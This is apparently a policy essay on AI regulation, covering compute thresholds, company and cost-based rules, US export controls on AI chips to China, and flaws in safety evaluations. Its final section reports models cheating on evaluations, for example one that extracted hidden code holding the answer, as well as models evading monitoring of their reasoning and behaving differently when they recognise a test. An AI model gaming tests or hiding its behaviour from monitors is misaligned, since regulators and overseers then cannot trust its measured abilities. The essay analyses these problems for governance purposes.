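Ball argues that many thresholds would have missed reasoning models that were clearly at the frontier. He is right about DeepSeek's R1, but probably wrong that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have missed o1, because Epoch thinks OpenAI built o1 on a model that had already passed it.

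OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, was an even harder case for the thresholds. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better model with less total compute by concentrating on post-training. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to take more compute again. Epoch estimated from GPT-4.5's test scores that its training took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That method is typically wrong by a factor of about two, so either model could have been above or below 10^26, and a regulator would have to demand the real figures from OpenAI.

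A model can also perform better after all training has ended if its user gives it more computation for each question, which lets it reason for longer or try many answers. If a model solves a hard programming problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 – 0.98^100, or about 87%. Repeated attempts help most where a correct answer is easy to recognise, as when a program either runs or fails.

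Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a threshold could in this way become as powerful as one above it. There are limits, because many models eventually stop improving however much computation they get. But he sees no easy way to count computation at the time of use toward the threshold, since the total would then depend on what each customer did with the model. A developer could not report that total before training, and the main attraction of measuring compute was that developers could report it in advance. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that neither the AI Act nor the old American order attached any duty to computation at the time of use.

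### How quickly a threshold decays

Better methods steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If an ability takes *C* FLOP today and training becomes *r* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / *r*^*t*

The table starts with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold. Its last column assumes chips that run continuously at 10^15 operations a second.

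| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 | Chips that could do it in a year, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | About 350 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | About 90 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months | About 12 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 1 |

After two years, the European threshold still covers the ability only if efficiency improves at the slowest rate, and then only barely. The American threshold stops covering it as soon as efficiency improves at all.

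All four rates lie within the range of published estimates, which *The Closing Window* (2026) gives as three to 60 times a year. Ball's figure of around 400% a year amounts to a fivefold gain. Estimates differ this much partly because researchers measure different things. The lowest comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, or fallen nearly threefold a year. Their data ended in 2023, before reasoning models, and most of the newer methods are not meant to improve text prediction. The highest comes from Aaron Scher, who looked in 2025 at how little compute later developers needed to match test scores that others had already reached.

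Matching an existing model takes less compute than being the first to reach its level. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train the first model that passes a difficult chemistry exam. A year later, its own engineers could do the same from scratch with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while a smaller company trains a model on the first model's answers and reaches a passing score with 2 × 10^24. Efficiency has improved about threefold by one measure and 50-fold by the other, and both are correct. Estimates of the improvement vary even more because many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

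A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous ability from spreading should care most about the cheapest way to obtain it, so the faster rates are more relevant. But those rates probably overstate progress. A developer can prepare its model for a well-known test, so a small model may match a large one's score but do worse on unfamiliar work.

If regulators lower the threshold as dangerous models take less compute to train, it eventually reaches runs that nobody can monitor. *The Closing Window* warns that this kind of regulation would become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The bottom row of the table is close to that point, although its chip is an expensive one made for data centres. But an ability may become less dangerous as it takes less compute to train. By the time small companies can train a model that finds flaws in software,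 larger models may have found the same flaws and programmers may have repaired them. A regulator would then have less reason to lower its threshold. Regulators should not count on this for biological weapons, because a software update cannot protect people from them.

Lawmakers knew, or could have known, that compute thresholds become outdated. OpenAI reported in 2020 that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software would weaken many rules based on compute. The drafters of the AI Act instructed the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds as algorithms improved, so they were not relying on 10^25 to stay right. By contrast, few people outside the leading companies could have predicted in 2023 that reasoning models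 would succeed, and lawmakers who failed to predict it were unlucky.

### When the line covers ordinary models

A fixed threshold also comes to cover too many models as chips get cheaper and investment grows, because more developers pass it, including some whose models are years behind the best. According to Epoch AI, developers released only two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but over 40 in 2023. A law that set this threshold in 2020 to cover frontier models would soon have covered models of no special interest.

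The same is happening to the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name only a handful of models above it. Epoch now lists 33 and could not rule out another 22. The newest entries on its list date from mid-2025, so the true number in December 2026 must be higher. Only two of the listed models, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

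Only forecasts are available for later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from a period when larger training runs were the main way to improve models, so they would be too high if developers made a lasting shift to other methods.

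In Europe, an unnecessary duty to test and report is usually not a false refusal, because providers do not need approval. Providers do some extra work, and the regulator loses time it could have spent on a more dangerous model. That time is scarce, because the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning are right, there will be more than four models per person by the end of 2028. Under a licensing law like the one Sanders and Casar propose, the same models would have to wait for approval, and each harmless one would be a false refusal for as long as it waited.

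Regulators could limit the number of models covered by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker proposed a similar threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. These thresholds suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but they aren't based on how dangerous a model is. If the largest run grows fourfold, a threshold defined relative to it also rises fourfold, and a model that would have been reviewed last year may escape review this year even though it is just as dangerous.

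A single compute threshold cannot correct both errors. Regulators have reason to lower it because dangerous abilities take less and less compute to develop, but they also have reason to raise it because more and more ordinary models exceed it.

### The argument of 2024

Hooker disagreed with Heim and Koessler about compute thresholds. They wrote within a few months of each other, when GPT-4 was still among the best models and nobody had released a reasoning model. Hooker called the thresholds "shortsighted". Her main evidence was that small models had begun to beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

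Those names give the number of parameters, 8 billion and 180 billion, so Falcon has more than 20 times as many. But compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so by the formula used for DeepSeek-V3, Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, roughly five times as much. Hooker's example still supports her point, because the better model used less compute, but it exaggerates the difference.

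At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, according to Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*. Her argument that thresholds overlook small models did not obviously benefit her employer, since no Cohere model appears on Epoch's list.

Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood the thresholds' purpose. In their view, regulators should use compute as an initial filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers have to do. They compared this with the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU without treating them all as harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise advised against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

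This is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless, since the developer of such a model does some extra work and the tests then clear it. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that some small models are dangerous, because nobody looks more closely at a model that falls below the threshold. Events since 2024 have made this second complaint the more serious one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, defended thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute". If Epoch is right about GPT-5, that is no longer reliably true.

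Compute thresholds still have some value. Most of the models that have frightened governments came from companies with very large computers, and a regulator that ignored compute would need another way to learn about a run before it started. Ansari, writing in September 2026, also considers thresholds useful as a first screen but insufficient on their own.

### Choosing by company, by cost or by test

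Ball would regulate companies instead of models, as in his certification scheme. Future models may keep learning while people use them, so it may become hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A company is easier to identify. A law aimed at companies could cover everything a frontier developer does, including its internal use of unreleased models, its security and its research practices. It would apply whether a model became capable through pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

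Lawmakers would still need a rule for choosing which companies to regulate. California's revenue test would miss a company that has investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's yearly spending on AI research and development instead, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. That test would cover well-funded start-ups, but not a newcomer that spends little because it imitates others.

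Regulating companies creates other problems. Unless the law exempts harmless products, a large company's duties could extend to software that recommends films. A company could also move risky research to a separate firm, so the law would have to treat firms under common ownership as one. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, supervising the company does little to control how other people modify the model.

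A spending threshold could also apply to a single training run. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

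Unlike a compute threshold, a cost threshold does not cover more ordinary models as chips get cheaper. But cheaper chips make it more likely to miss models that it should cover. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4 times a year. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year, and a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for under $6 million in two years. DeepSeek's reported cost for training V3 was already $5.6 million. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier research, so a law based on cost would also have to specify which expenses count.

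The most direct approach is to regulate models that have shown a dangerous ability in a test. This would cover small models that are dangerous and exempt large ones that are not. However, a developer can't test a model until it is at least partly trained, which is too late for a rule that requires protecting the training run from thieves. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of models to test.

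These invented cases show where each method goes wrong. The start-up has no sales and spends $400 million a year on research.

| Model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Company revenue over $500 million | Run cost over $100 million | Company research over $1 billion a year | Fails an accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company's dangerous model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $4 million | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
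| Start-up's dangerous model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $140 million | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Newcomer's dangerous model, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, $2 million | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large company's harmless translation model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $140 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the test classifies all four cases correctly, and that result assumes the test is accurate. Some duties, such as security, have to begin before a test is possible, and a law could apply these to any company that exceeded either the compute or the research threshold. That still wouldn't cover the newcomer, which would require a much lower compute threshold with a duty that costs much less to meet.

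Suppose developers release 300 models a year trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, 30 of them with more than 10^26. Five of the 300 are dangerous, three above 10^26 and two below. A full review costs $5 million and a short test costs $50,000. Reviewing only the 30 largest models costs $150 million and finds three of the dangerous ones. Giving all 300 the short test costs $15 million. If the test picks out four of the dangerous models and 16 harmless ones, full reviews of those 20 cost another $100 million. The regulator then finds one more dangerous model and spends $35 million less. If the short test picks out only two of the five dangerous models, the regulator would do better to keep the crude 10^26 threshold, which finds three.

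## Mistaken controls on AI chips

Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which training runs to examine. Export controls on chips are meant to prevent some of those runs. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most powerful AI chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, to China. When it announced the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), which issues the licences, said that advanced computing could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses.

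For such a rule to work, BIS has to pick a property of the chip that matters for AI and that Nvidia cannot reduce without making a much worse product. It also has to predict how quickly Nvidia will redesign its chips, how many banned chips smugglers will bring in, and how soon Chinese companies will make their own. The last prediction is the hardest, because the ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls also depend on BIS being able to find out where a chip goes after its sale, and to stop banned buyers from renting chips abroad or combining many weaker ones. The controls don't give BIS a way to do these things.

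### A limit on the wrong speed

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits. The first was on total performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The thousands of chips in a supercomputer have to exchange results constantly, so slow links should make a chip less useful for large training runs.

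About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it did the same to the faster H100 to make the H800, and neither new chip needed a licence.

The slower links did little to hold back training. If each step of a training run takes H100s one second of arithmetic and 0.2 seconds of data exchange, the exchange takes 0.45 seconds on H800s, making the whole step about 21% longer. Engineers can reduce this delay by making the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. DeepSeek did this when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, according to its technical report.

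In October 2023, BIS removed link speed from the rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes link speed as the property around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its total performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Performance density is total performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density limit, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. A lower tier began at a total performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily.

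| Chip | Total performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
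| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 limit was a technocratic error. BIS could have learned from chip engineers that Nvidia could slow the links without changing the rest of the chip. In 2023 it said that chips below the old limits had still been useful for training advanced AI. Lobbying probably doesn't explain the correction, which cost Nvidia sales. But the correction took a year, and in August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, many of them A800s.

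### Sorting countries into tiers

Banned chips could still reach China through other countries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a rule that covered the whole world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule let 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, buy chips without a licence, capped sales to many other countries and kept the presumption against sales to the most sensitive ones. It also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute (*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025).

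The rule depended on two forecasts: that without it, many chips sold to middle-tier countries would end up serving China, and that those countries would accept a cap rather than turn to Chinese suppliers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. As a result, neither forecast was tested. The underlying law remained, and the Commerce Department used it for the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

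The department said the tiers would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, but a new administration with different views on trade and diplomacy might have dropped it anyway. The simplest explanation is therefore that the government's aims changed, and no one can tell from the public record how much Nvidia's campaign contributed.

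The delay in replacing the rule is harder to defend. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would develop a replacement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), but did not publish one for 18 months. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that in the meantime, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

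### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. It has about 15% of the H100's total performance, but its memory is faster, which makes it surprisingly good at answering users' questions. To produce each token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory. For a model with 70 gigabytes of active parameters, an H100 can do this about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

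BIS set the 2023 limits mainly to restrict training. Engineers already knew that memory speed mattered for running models, so leaving it out was partly an error. The omission became much more important after September 2024, when reasoning models began to use far more computation per question, a change few officials could have predicted. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, as Covington (2024) reports. Chinese chipmakers then needed a licence to buy the memory separately, but Chinese companies could still buy it inside an H20.

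The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The halt closed the gap in the 2023 limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials defended the reversal by saying that Chinese companies might already have access to chips at least as good as the H20, as Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين* reports. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued in a letter that the H20 was far better than anything China could produce, and that Huawei's manufacturer would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B AI chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025). Even if a few Chinese chips matched the H20, China might not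 have been able to make enough of them.

Moolenaar wanted BIS to keep its limit just above the best chip that China could make in large numbers. Unlike a fixed limit, this one would not become outdated, but BIS would have to estimate Chinese production, which he and Lutnick disagreed about.

Security was probably not the only consideration. Lutnick linked the H20 to negotiations over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. That payment does not make the chips less useful to a foreign army.

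In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total performance. A BIS rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption against such sales with case-by-case review for chips with a total performance below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. Sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and a US laboratory had to test the chips first, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

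Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped the decision would slow China's progress towards making its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips out of reach. But the evidence behind the decision may have been wrong. Press reports said that Huawei's progress had influenced Trump. Moolenaar replied in another letter, described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, that Huawei had obtained the chip illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He added that Huawei's next chip, made entirely in China, would probably be worse. If he was right, officials could have known, because reports about the Taiwanese parts had appeared a year earlier.

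Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbied hard for H200 sales. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Huang told Congress the White House had asked for Nvidia's reported $25 million donation to Trump's new ballroom. According to a Democratic congressman quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified that Trump personally negotiated with Huang over the government's 25% cut of H200 sales.

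Teter also testified about how the Commerce Department set its conditions. According to a House committee's summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), the department showed Nvidia a draft in early 2026. Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and Teter then explained the Chinese companies' position to American officials on a call.

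Consulting the industry about a rule is normal, and nobody has established whether the department accepted any of the edits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, passes on an unconfirmed report that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. Seeing the objections would show whether staff had found a risk that he ignored. BIS appears to have approved only part of what companies requested. By May 2026 it had approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips they had applied to ship, and Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

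The H200 decision was therefore a change of aims, and lobbying very probably contributed to it. But the public record does not show whether Trump would have decided differently without Huang's lobbying, so it does not establish capture.

Officials had worried about how many chips to let China have, but the policy also depended on Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips and withheld permission for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them to China.

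### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS finally issued a rule on rented chips. It requires a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of total performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

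A Chinese company with 750 H100s could still repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed, or about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so a company that rented 750 chips in each of several unlinked ones might stay within the limit, although it would struggle to train one model across them.

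BIS may also have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The agency had also supported a bill that would have given it authority to regulate such services. It now claims that the 2023 rule already banned such rentals.

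The announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which suggests the Commerce Department was reluctant. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?* repeats an Axios report that Trump had approved action against suspected chip smuggling three times, in May, August and November, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted each time. A department spokesperson denied part of the account. If the account is accurate, the delay did not come from a lack of information or legal power, so better technical staff would not have prevented it.

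### What the controls did to Chinese AI

DeepSeek's V3 and its successor R1 relied on H800s, which the company could buy legally because of the mistake in the 2022 rule. People who think the controls failed usually cite these models, which are good evidence against a limit on link speed but weak evidence about what a better rule would have done.

Chinese developers have often said they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, attributes gaps in the model's knowledge to its having less training compute than the leading closed models. When BIS restricted rentals, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The amount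 of smuggling suggests the chip shortage is real, though it is also a convenient excuse for a weak model.

Estimates of that smuggling are very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned AI chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s there that year. Those would have matched the total performance of about 150,000 H100s, so smugglers may have brought in nearly as much computing power as Nvidia sold legally. On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged in the Senate that computers containing restricted chips were reaching China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

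The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Such patterns could show what kind of chip was used but not where it was, so the developers may have rented the chips abroad.

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Even a gap this short could reflect a large shortage of chips, so it doesn't show that the controls failed. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year, which is within the range of published estimates, a developer with a fifth of its competitor's compute will be seven months behind. However, nobody knows what the gap would have been without the controls, and Chinese developers can narrow it by training their models on the answers of American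 models.

The case that the controls worked rests on the quantity of chips. Moolenaar's letter contrasted Huawei's 200,000 chips with the more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy in 2025. Moolenaar advocates strict controls, but even if he underestimated Huawei's production fivefold, the American figure would be more than 14 times as large. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers and rented chips in other countries, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips had been good enough and plentiful. Controls that companies can partly evade still make each chip more expensive and harder to get, and that matters more as developers need chips to run their models as well as to train them.

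The argument that the controls backfired depends on how China responds. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) quotes Huang arguing that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. He has a large financial interest in selling chips to China, but Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports him, because a country that expected to depend on Nvidia for years would have taken the chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings essay arguing that Chinese engineers also learned to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce. However, DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use those methods too.

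China wanted to make its own chips before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. The controls probably made that effort more urgent and brought it more customers, since Chinese companies now had a reason to replace Nvidia's chips. Gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment then made the effort easier. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports a House committee's finding that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of this equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

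So far, the evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers is stronger than the evidence that they helped them. That could change if Huawei learns to make millions of good chips a year without foreign parts. Neither Huang nor Moolenaar has shown how soon that will happen, and BIS would need a reliable estimate to know whether its next limit should be higher or lower.

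## Safety tests that mislead the regulator

A regulator can test models directly instead of inferring their abilities from the size of a training run, but its decisions then depend on the quality of its tests. A test can mislead because its makers made mistakes, because the model is too capable for it, or because the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers measured all three problems in 2026.

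### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about 18 months to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers fixed in an open-source program. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and its fix has to pass tests that it cannot see.

Three engineers reviewed each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in February 2026, of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that had given a model trouble. The 82 faulty problems make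 up 16% of the set, and the 362 that the engineers did not review again may include more.

Most of the faults made the checks reject correct work. In one problem, the checks required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug but chose another name would fail. If nobody could solve the 82 problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. An official might have concluded that AI progress was slowing, when in fact the models were running out of solvable problems.

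Other scores were too high because the problems and their solutions were online and had ended up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound problem and no broken ones would score only about 70%, so the best models must have passed at least roughly a third of the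 broken ones. Some broken problems have checks so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

OpenAI benefits from a finding that tests underrate its models, but the audits also embarrassed it because it had vetted the first set of tests and recommended the second. OpenAI has withdrawn that recommendation.

An agency that relied on either set could have found the faults by paying for a similar review, so relying on it would have been a technocratic error. Reviewing each of 138 problems six times, at an hour per review, would take one engineer about five months. Keeping a test secret stops models from memorising the answers, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes, so an agency with secret tests has even more reason to pay for its own reviewers.

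### A model too capable for the test

METR measures a model's abilities by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

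| How METR marked cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

The marking mattered so much because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In a simplified version of the curve that METR fits to its results, a model with a time horizon of *h* hours completes a task of *t* hours with probability

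1 / (1 + *t* / *h*)

Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 20 hours. A model with a 100-hour horizon should complete 83% of them, and one with a 300-hour horizon 94%. The difference is about one task in ten, so a single disputed result could triple the estimate. To tell such models apart, METR would need many more tasks that take people weeks, and those are slow and expensive to create. More careful marking of the existing tasks would not help much.

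METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones in software and research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but a regulator could not safely use the same method. A developer could choose which scores to share, and the trend is least useful for judging a model far ahead of it, which is the kind a regulator most needs to catch.

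The right estimate for an official to use depends on what she is worried about. If she wants to know whether the model could do weeks of honest research alone, she should count cheating as failure. If she is worried about break-ins, cheating is evidence that the model is skilled at finding ways around restrictions.

More recent models appear to cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the start-up Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low figure may be good news, but in June METR had warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written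 reasoning in some tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked which were tests. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models guessed "test" too often. In his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for an early 2025 Anthropic model and 20.6% for experimental ones.

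The 2026 figures come mainly from system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In May Anthropic thought awareness had only modest effects on the behaviour of its Opus 4.8 model. In June it called the rates for Mythos 5 significant and added that the model did not always put its awareness into words.

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Three earlier models scored between 32% and 36%. Anthropic got these figures by examining the models' internal states. Hobbhahn's figures probably rest on a different method, so the two sets should not be joined into one trend. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's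 behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

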